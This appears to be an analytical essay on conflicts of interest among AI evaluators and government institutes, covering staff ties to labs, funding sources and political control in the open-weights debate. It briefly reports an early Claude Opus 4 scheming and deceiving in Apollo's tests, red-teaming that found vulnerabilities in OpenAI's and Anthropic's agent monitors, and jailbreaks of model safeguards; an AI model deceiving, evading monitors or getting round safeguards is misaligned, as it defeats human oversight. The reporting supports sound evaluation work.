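At least three of nine people who lead or recently led UK AISI, METR or Apollo Research had worked for a closed laboratory.

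| Leader | Post | Earlier work | Job at a closed laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry de Zoete | Director, UK AISI | Government adviser, start-up founder | None listed |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer, UK AISI | Civil service | None listed |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AISI | Led OpenAI's governance team | Yes |
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK AISI | Google Brain, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Yes |
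| Chris Summerfield | Research director, UK AISI | Oxford professor who collaborated with DeepMind | Unclear |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, UK AISI | Technology investor and entrepreneur | None listed |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive, METR | OpenAI; worked with DeepMind's chief scientist | Yes |
| Emma Abele | Executive director, METR (early 2025) | Fluid mechanics, education | None listed |
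| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive, Apollo Research | Academic machine-learning research | None listed |

Most of the UK entries come from the AI Security Institute's description of its leaders in June 2026. De Zoete and Burnikell took up their posts in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). A UK government announcement describes Summerfield as having collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. If that included a job there, the count rises to four. The career details for Barnes and Abele come from METR's *Beth Barnes* and *Emma Abele* pages.

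The count is too small to support a percentage, and for METR and Apollo Research it covers only three people. It leaves out Chris Painter, whom METR names as its president. It also covers only leaders, but UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits. We can't tell from past jobs who still owns shares, and an investor such as Hogarth could have a financial interest in a laboratory without having worked for one.

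At UK AISI, the two people with clear ties to closed laboratories hold the top technical posts, while the director and the chief strategy officer came from government. An advocate might worry that people from closed laboratories decide what counts as a good test while the civil servants run the office, but that division isn't strict. Nate Burnikell, who came from government, previously set the institute's research strategy and led its research and evaluation teams, according to his UK government page.

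### Whether the ties show in the findings

METR has several times published work that embarrassed a closed laboratory, which organisations would rarely do if their staff were protecting laboratories where they used to work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50% within three months, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

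METR also objected to how Anthropic handled the answers. Anthropic contacted five employees who had initially given an answer other than the lowest one and asked them to clarify. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and months of public use. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

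That review offers little evidence about loyalty to an old employer, since Barnes came from OpenAI, not Anthropic. A better test came in October 2026, when METR published a study of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had published a similar study of Anthropic's system in March.

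Apollo Research went further in 2025, when it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4. It advised Anthropic, a closed laboratory, not to release that version, even inside the company, because the model schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this unwelcome advice along with its own test results and released a later version in which it said it had largely fixed the problem.

All these findings come from work that the laboratories had agreed to, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. Any findings that a laboratory suppressed would be missing from this list. A company can also benefit from mild criticism, because it makes the assessor's eventual approval more convincing. But advice against a release is not mild, and METR's complaints about the survey were specific enough for others to judge.

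An advocate could accept all this and still be suspicious, because an assessor who is harsh on Anthropic may be unfair to an open model too. In each case the assessor found more reason to worry than the company had acknowledged, as people who already expected danger would tend to do. The evidence therefore counts against loyalty to closed laboratories, but not against a shared belief in catastrophe.

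Findings that went against the assessor's own expectations would be more useful here, and METR has published at least one. In a 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they thought the tools had made them faster. METR worries about rapid AI progress, yet it published evidence that AI was less useful than people believed. This is only one result, and it had nothing to do with releasing weights.

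An assessor could check for this kind of bias by removing the names from a set of test results, giving them to staff with and without ties to closed laboratories, and comparing their verdicts. If the staff with ties rated the same results as more dangerous when told that the model was open, they might be biased, or they might be correctly allowing for weaker safeguards. Asking them to rate only what the model can do would show which.

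### The argument from scarce expertise

The main argument against simply excluding everyone who has worked for a closed laboratory is that too few good evaluators would remain. A model often fails a hard task until somebody finds the right instructions, tools and number of attempts, and people who build the strongest models get the most practice at this. An evaluator without that skill may report that a model can't do something when it can. Excluding former staff could therefore make assessments less accurate, mostly by making models look safer than they are. Some open-source advocates might be happy with that for a while, but they would probably face much stricter rules if a model that had passed its assessment helped someone carry out an attack.

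Governments have made this argument from the start. When UK AISI hired Irving from Google DeepMind in early 2024, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said Britain could lead in AI safety only by attracting top talent, according to UKTN (2024). The institute then had 24 researchers and wanted to triple that number within the year. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving urged other technical people to make the same move. Private evaluators recruit from a similar pool, and METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs".

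Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors with deep expertise and freedom from commercial and political influence. They think the supply of auditors has to grow rapidly, and recommend disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or SaferAI, which could gain from a larger market for audits. Brundage used to work at OpenAI. These ties don't disprove the shortage, but an advocate may also want evidence of it from another source.

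The argument is also weaker because people can learn to test models elsewhere. Universities and security companies teach the skills, and UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its evaluations. A graduate student can practise testing a strong open-weight model, including by removing its safeguards, without working for the company that made it. Because the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, much of that experience should carry over. So the shortage is a good reason not to ban former laboratory staff today, but it doesn't justify relying on them indefinitely.

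An assessor could have former staff of closed laboratories test the limits of what a model can do, and have people without such ties decide how dangerous the results are. Open-source advocates would still have to trust the measurements, at least until outsiders could repeat them.

### Ties to the open side

Evaluators can also have ties to open-model companies, and some have ties to both sides. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks, signed the July 2026 open letter on open weights. In November, OpenAI named it one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI from within. Goodfire plausibly benefits commercially from open release, since its methods need access to a model's internals, which anyone can examine if the model is open. It also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which controls its access. OpenAI signed the same letter, so a signature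 alone doesn't show which side a company is on.

Assessors with ties to closed laboratories also work on open models. In 2025 METR reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test the risks of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and made recommendations, some of which OpenAI followed. METR had no power over the release, but its involvement suggests that having a founder from OpenAI doesn't necessarily make an evaluator hostile to open weights.

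An evaluator hired from Hugging Face or Mistral would have the same four ties, but to the open side. Old colleagues, shares, the hope of another job and a sincere belief that openness protects people from concentrated power would all make it easier to call an open model safe. If a past job at OpenAI disqualifies someone from judging open models, a past job at Mistral should too. If an assessor hired from both sides, its staff would have a motive to look for mistakes in each other's work, though this alone would not make the assessor neutral.

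## Checking who pays the assessor

Testing a strong model takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. Philanthropists, taxpayers or the model's developer can pay for this, and a developer can also give the assessor free use of its models. An assessor paid by a closed developer has an incentive to be too lenient with that developer, while one funded by donors who fear the release of powerful models could be too hard on open ones.

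### Fees, credits, donations and taxes

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and if one agency refused to give a top rating, the bank could try another. The agencies therefore had a reason to be generous, and investors bought risky mortgage debt with a top rating. AI developers also choose their evaluators, and often pay them.

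The usual protection is a rule that the fee can't depend on the result, but an evaluator can still lose future work over a harsh report. Suppose an evaluator charges $300,000 per assessment and hopes for six more from the same developer. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing that developer from 10% to 30%, the report costs the evaluator an average of $360,000 in future fees (20% of $1.8 million), which is more than the fee for the current assessment.

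An evaluator that has contracts with OpenAI but not with Z.ai risks losing future income if it criticises OpenAI's models, but not if it criticises Z.ai's. It could therefore treat an open model unfairly, even if it has nothing against openness, because it is more careful not to offend its customers.

Free model use creates a similar pressure, but outsiders find it harder to price. Developers usually supply it as tokens, the chunks of text they charge for. An evaluator can't pay salaries with tokens, but it may need many of them to test an AI agent properly, and the developer can stop supplying them. The developer of an open model has less of this leverage because the evaluator can download the weights and run them on rented computers. The rent can make an open model more expensive to test than a closed model with free tokens.

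Donors usually have no model to sell, but they help decide which evaluators exist. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that funding becomes capture once it weakens an organisation's ability to produce findings that threaten the funder's interests, even if everyone is honest and no such finding has come up yet. A donor can also influence a whole field by funding only groups that already share its view of the danger, without ever complaining about a report.

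An assessor funded by taxes doesn't depend on customers or donors, but politicians can cut its budget if it embarrasses them. CAISI depends on Congress and the Commerce Department for its money. Government pay may also be too low to keep good evaluators. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, said that government AI safety institutes have had a hard time retaining staff. Berger has an interest in saying so, since he was arguing that philanthropy should fill the gap.

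### What four evaluators disclose

METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Epoch AI have made quite different choices about money.

| Evaluator | Donors and investors | Payments from AI developers | Government money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Many donors, including The Audacious Project and Schmidt Sciences | None, but significant free model use | UK AISI; small EU AI Office contract |
| Apollo Research | Venture investors and some philanthropy | Market-rate fees | Not stated |
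| SecureBio | Includes $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation for outbreak detection | Costs of some evaluations | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | Mostly Coefficient Giving | Contracts with several closed developers | UK and EU consultations |

METR has the strictest rule of the four. It takes no money from AI companies, and it can't accept donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. Its first large grant came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes plans to use the money to test whether AI systems can act on their own, alongside work on misuse at the research institute RAND. METR names its main donors but doesn't say how much each gives, so outsiders can't tell whether it could afford to lose one.

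Apollo Research started as a project funded by philanthropy, including an early grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can take investment but has a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) announced a first investment round led by the venture firm 50Y and a new business selling tools that monitor AI agents. The company has reserved board seats for "mission directors" who are independent of it and its funders and can put the mission ahead of other considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warnings about advanced AI, holds the first seat.

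The new business creates a conflict that the older rules may not cover. Apollo Research refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, though it accepts payment under evaluation contracts. It published that rule two months before announcing the product business, and the rule doesn't mention product sales. Apollo could end up evaluating a closed developer that is also a large customer for its monitoring software.

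SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It states in each public report which arrangement applies. OpenAI paid the costs when SecureBio evaluated GPT-5.5 in April 2026. At the time, SecureBio's separate detection division, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, was waiting to hear about a grant from the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI's business, and the two have almost identical boards.

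SecureBio published an unflattering evaluation anyway. On several tests, GPT-5.5 seemed to refuse a dangerous question but then gave a closely related answer that was just as useful. The detection division later received $17.2 million, which SecureBio may not spend on evaluating AI. The evaluation is decent evidence that the pending grant didn't silence the evaluators, though nobody outside SecureBio can know whether they would have written a harsher report without it.

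Epoch AI's *Funders* gives exact amounts for most of the larger donations it has received. The grants listed from Coefficient Giving since June 2022 add up to about $47.8 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96% of the combined total. That total leaves out small donations, one grant of undisclosed size and income from contracts. Epoch AI also invests part of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.

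### The charge against Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics say that it pays for much of the research on AI risk, the evaluators and the people who advise governments, that its funders and leaders have had close ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic would gain from limits on open models. They conclude that the money produces findings and policies that protect Anthropic, but this could be false even if the other three claims are true.

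The claim about scale is largely right. Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion of AI grants from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, in 2026, according to its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI alongside METR, received $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures account for a large share of AI safety philanthropy, and invites other donors to correct its blind spots. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* describes strategy meetings in which organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

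Several links to Anthropic are also on record:

- **Investment.** Anthropic listed Moskovitz among the investors in its $124 million first funding round in 2021. Moskovitz moved the stake, by then worth an estimated $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna said that this would let any large return go back into philanthropy and would dispel the perception of a conflict.
- **Board membership.** Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced in May 2024 that Muehlhauser was leaving it to concentrate on the philanthropic work.
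- **Family and employment.** Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*, that Karnofsky had joined in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. Karnofsky had also been on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021.

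Muehlhauser's board seat, which he held until 2024, seems the most serious of these, because he helped govern a closed developer and also decided which outside groups got money to work on AI policy. Moskovitz can no longer profit personally from the stake he transferred, but a charity that holds shares in Anthropic will have more to give away when Anthropic does well.

Evaluators that don't rely on Coefficient Giving can still have donors with a stake in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in it. Tallinn gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025 and is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, funds both Epoch AI and METR. METR also has donors who work at Jane Street, a trading firm that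 bought Anthropic shares in 2024. METR bans donations from employees of frontier developers, but the ban doesn't cover investors.

Anthropic's employees may soon become much bigger donors. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026 that the seven co-founders' pledges alone were worth about $37.8 billion. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to possible reviewers. Coefficient Giving is soliciting new donors, and Anthropic executives favour it, according to Smith. Berger said Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" when asked whether it was becoming the company's charitable arm.

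Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that closed laboratories such as Anthropic stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights. It names David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics who share Lambert's worry about regulatory capture.

### Funded advisers in Washington

Politico made the charge widely known in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. Horizon denied pushing its fellows towards particular policies.

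In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped and defended this as a normal part of its work. If the aim was to restrict open models, the order was a poor way to do it. The Commerce Department report it commissioned on open weights, published in July 2024, recommended monitoring open models for risks instead of restricting them.

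The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) added details from documents the newspaper had obtained under freedom of information law. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of the centre's funding. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, where he used a law that lets agencies borrow university staff to bring in Ben Buchanan, also from CSET. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

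Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same hiring law. The newspaper asked RAND, which Matheny now heads, for comment but reported no reply. Senator Ted Cruz had complained about such arrangements in 2024, claiming that large AI companies were advancing an anti-competitive agenda from inside the government.

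The documents show that a small network of people hired one another, but they are weaker evidence that a donor bought a policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Anthropic was a new company with no product when Buchanan joined the White House, and its letter about chips came four years later. Many people had military reasons for wanting to limit Chinese access to advanced chips. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

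### Telling a financial motive from a sincere belief

A funder who wants to protect Anthropic's profits and one who fears a catastrophe could both pay for research on the dangers of open models. Their grants would usually look the same, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions.

A funder protecting an investment in Anthropic would want evaluators to go easy on a dangerous Anthropic model, while one who feared catastrophe would want them to judge it as harshly as an open model. If a harmless open model took customers from Claude, only the investor would have a reason to restrict it. An outsider could look at which studies the funder supported, whether it kept supporting people after they criticised Anthropic, and whether its priorities changed after the shares moved in 2025.

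Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, which suggests that their concern is sincere. The foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and neither it nor the couple owns a stake in OpenAI. Transformer published its sceptical article about Anthropic's donors even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Redwood's work on the Hugging Face break-in doesn't show which motive the funders have, because it embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, which fits both sincere concern about AI risk and a wish to help Anthropic.

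Coefficient Giving also has critics who want much stricter limits on AI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A funder concerned only with preventing catastrophe might well support a campaign to pause AI development, including Anthropic's. But it might also reject the campaign because it expected it to fail, so one refusal is weak evidence of Coefficient Giving's motives. A list of rejected applications, with reasons, would be much more informative about those motives than the list of grants.

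Belief explains the record better than profit does, mostly because the belief came first. That should make an advocate less worried about corruption, but not less worried about error. A sincere funder can support a whole field of people who overestimate the same danger. A 2023 critique of research on open models and bioweapons complained that much of it was funded by Coefficient Giving. Money from donors who disagree with Coefficient Giving might help correct that.

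### The FrontierMath case

Epoch AI's work with OpenAI shows how a developer's funding can damage a test even if the evaluator reports every score honestly. In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of new and very difficult mathematics problems on which the best models scored below 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

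Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and an online complaint in January 2025 made this widely known. Epoch AI said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until about the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI owned the 300 questions it had commissioned and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had agreed verbally not to train on them.

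No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke that promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. In its own test, OpenAI used a different version of the model and more computing power, which could explain OpenAI's higher score. Even so, OpenAI could study an exam that its open competitors couldn't see. Without training on the questions, it could still have used them to decide, for instance, which mathematical skills to improve.

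Epoch AI then set aside 50 questions whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. It now promises to disclose all industry sponsorship and data-access agreements, and its funding page lists the FrontierMath contract. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving (then still Open Philanthropy) gave Epoch AI $70,000 to improve FrontierMath. Schmidt Sciences later funded a pilot set of unsolved problems, which have no answer key for a sponsor to see. Epoch AI has fixed most of the secrecy, but OpenAI remains a customer, with contracts in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for software to check answers to the unsolved problems.

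### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for the polluters

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). State rules required certain plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly moved about half of the 473 plants in the study to a new system.

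Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements. Engineers then revisited some plants unannounced and repeated the readings, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while the researchers' own measurements put the share at 59%. Many auditors wrote down readings just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant's reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest people.

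The plants also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This suggests that plants cleaned up once they could no longer count on a false report.

For AI, the experiment supports taking the choice of assessor away from the developer, which is a stronger remedy than asking assessors to disclose their fees. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund along these lines. Back-checks should work especially well for published open models, since a second team wouldn't need the developer's permission.

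But AI lacks some of what made the reform work in Gujarat. The engineers could compare an auditor's reading with the amount of smoke from a chimney, and the law set a limit on that amount. Back-checking an AI evaluation could show that a model completed a hacking task, but not that its release has a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe. It would be just as hard to pay assessors a bonus for the accuracy of that estimate. Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified assessors, and there are few.

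AI assessors may also err in the opposite direction from Gujarat's auditors, who were too lenient because polluters paid them. The reform removed that pressure. But if AI assessors exaggerate the danger of open models because they share a mistaken belief, random assignment would just pick another assessor who shares it. It would correct leniency towards closed developers much better than it would correct alarm about open ones.

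It also matters who pays into the pool. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million for safety research and independent evaluations, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic partners. Pooling makes it harder for one of those companies to reward a favourable result. It offers less protection against interests the companies share, such as keeping out cheaper competitors, so an open-source advocate would want companies that depend on open models to contribute too.

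### Who profits from open weights

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains if thousands of companies run their own models instead of renting access to a few closed ones. Cloud companies can charge for hosting a model they license for free. Developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai give away weights and sell hosted versions. Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged Meta's interest in 2024, when he argued for open release and noted that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business.

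These companies also fund advocates and the organisations around them. Hugging Face's investors include Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon. In August 2023 Andreessen Horowitz gave its first grants to open-source AI developers, including Jeremy Howard. Nvidia committed $77 million in 2025 to a project for open models at the Allen Institute for AI, where Nathan Lambert then worked. An advocate who thinks a grant from Coefficient Giving discredits an evaluator should be equally troubled by this funding.

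The same evidence can help show whether money or belief explains a position. Howard's essay against licensing appeared a month before the grant, so the grant can't easily explain it. Lambert publicly doubted his claim about Claude Mythos Preview, and those doubts don't benefit a company that sells chips. Nvidia seems more selective about openness. It wants other companies to publish their weights but keeps proprietary much of CUDA, the software that ties programmers to its chips.

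Meta's motives are harder to judge. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it released openly, and cited new safety concerns. By then Meta was also spending heavily to catch up with the closed labs, so it had a commercial reason to keep its best models to itself.

Several large companies have financial interests on both sides of the open-weights debate. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic and also published the weights of Ergo. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and organised the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. A donation from one of them wouldn't push an assessor in an obvious direction, but it would still give the assessor a reason to avoid offending the donor. Rules about money tend not to cover such cases. METR's ban, for example, wouldn't obviously apply to somebody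 at a chip maker whose fortune depended on open models staying legal.

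## Checking government institutes for political control

No company owns CAISI or UK AISI, and neither depends on developers' fees or private donations, but politicians choose their leaders, set their budgets and can stop them from publishing. Politicians may also want to help their own country's companies or punish a company they dislike. CAISI's turbulent 2026 is a good test of whether public ownership makes an assessor neutral.

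The centre's official job isn't neutral. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists unclassified testing for dangerous abilities among the centre's duties, along with guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards. The centre is also supposed to look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' models, but has no matching duty for American ones. This doesn't show that its staff skew their measurements, but a developer who builds on Kimi or GLM would have to accept assessments from a body whose job includes helping those models' American competitors.

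### The June order and the pause in reports

The White House helped run CAISI before the summer. Collin Burns lost the director's job in April. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. They were Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about Microsoft, Google and xAI agreeing to submit new models for testing, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported. The department gave no reason.

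On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on testing advanced models before release. It calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The section on testing states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-approval for releasing a model.

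CAISI had tested unreleased models for years, but the order doesn't mention it. NIST's director consults on the design of the process but isn't among the officials the NSA director must consult about which models to cover.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, names Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and share the results within the government. Some officials thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group.

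### How Fable and Mythos went offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, in the same week. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to say that people could get past the safeguards on both models. On Friday night, 12 June, the government imposed export controls, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic ended up taking both models offline for everyone.

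Axios' *They screwed us* reports very different accounts from the administration and Anthropic. Administration officials said Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen, released the model anyway and failed to "honor" the June order. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the launch, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem. The order was voluntary and officials hadn't yet finished the framework, so it is hard to see what Anthropic had failed to honor.

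The government did have a security concern. It had already threatened export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic withdrew that access. But personal relations also seem to have mattered. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might simply be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A change of attitude would not normally resolve a finding of danger. Jassy's motives are also hard to judge, because Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

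CAISI apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the testing and briefing had little effect on the decision. The Commerce Department technically issued the order, but the outcome depended on a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. The ban was over by early August.

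The order targeted a closed model, but open-source advocates had good reason to treat it as a precedent. Officials complained that people could get past the model's safeguards. Anyone can train the safeguards out of an open model, so a government that treats a possible jailbreak as grounds for removal could block every capable open model. Officials also published no test results to justify the order, and outsiders could not check whether Fable was more dangerous than its competitors. A month later, Lambert predicted that a flag from the White House's testing scheme could alone stop an open release, which is close to what had happened to Anthropic.

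An open developer would also find a mistaken order harder to reverse. Fable had customers who noticed when it disappeared, and Anthropic could switch it back on. An order against an open model won't have much effect unless it comes before the weights are public, when the model has few or no outside users to complain.

Other people saw the episode as a reason to use open weights. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that open models become more attractive as the US government tightens control of American AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the ban, and businesses could run it on their own computers without worrying about a government order to Anthropic.

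### What CAISI published after the pause

In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. But at least three of its assessments came out after the Journal reported the pause. CAISI finished its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's report. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for publishing the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed in September.

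The pause must therefore have been either short or partial. A partial one seems more likely, because all three reports are about Chinese models and include closed American models only for comparison. But the focus on China began before the pause. The two earlier CAISI reports that Budd (2026) cites, from September 2025 and May 2026, were both about DeepSeek's models. Nobody has published the June instruction, so outsiders can't tell whether it covered only American models or whether officials made exceptions for Chinese ones.

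The November claim is too broad for another reason, at least by December, when NIST's AI news page listed new guidance from the centre on handling incidents during training and testing, along with the draft on uplift studies. The page showed no model evaluation after Kimi K3's, but it isn't a complete record, because it omitted the GLM-5.2 assessment.

CAISI also seems to have dropped propaganda and censorship from its July reports. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained about the omission in August. In its own AI plan, the administration had told CAISI to study how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". If the White House only wanted CAISI to make Chinese models look bad, this would be a strange subject to drop. General caution about publishing, or a shortage of staff, would explain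 the omission at least as well as political control would.

The centre had little leadership to resist political pressure at the time. Fall resigned on 20 July, between the two July releases. Khanna suggested that the White House had forced him out, but the Commerce Department said his appointment had been temporary. The department told Axios that it expected to name a successor within weeks, but it had not done so by November.

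Members of Congress from both parties asked for CAISI to publish more. Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios in June that published findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports help developers avoid unsafe Chinese models. Khanna asked why officials had blocked the reports and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. If either request succeeded, researchers who work with open models could check official results against their own. But in their letters, both lawmakers treated CAISI largely as a way to monitor a rival country, and neither asked it to judge open and closed models by the same standard.

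### The August framework leaves out open models

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and presented it to selected companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, so everything outsiders know about it comes from leaks.

According to people briefed at the White House, the framework covers only models that are closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. Axios found that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. The review is voluntary, but Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White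 House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought it risky to refuse, which is easy to understand after what had happened to Fable.

Under the exemption, American developers of open models don't have to hold back a finished model for a month or let officials with undefined criteria look for reasons to object. The framework also reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. That statement offers limited protection, because an order is most effective at stopping an open model before release.

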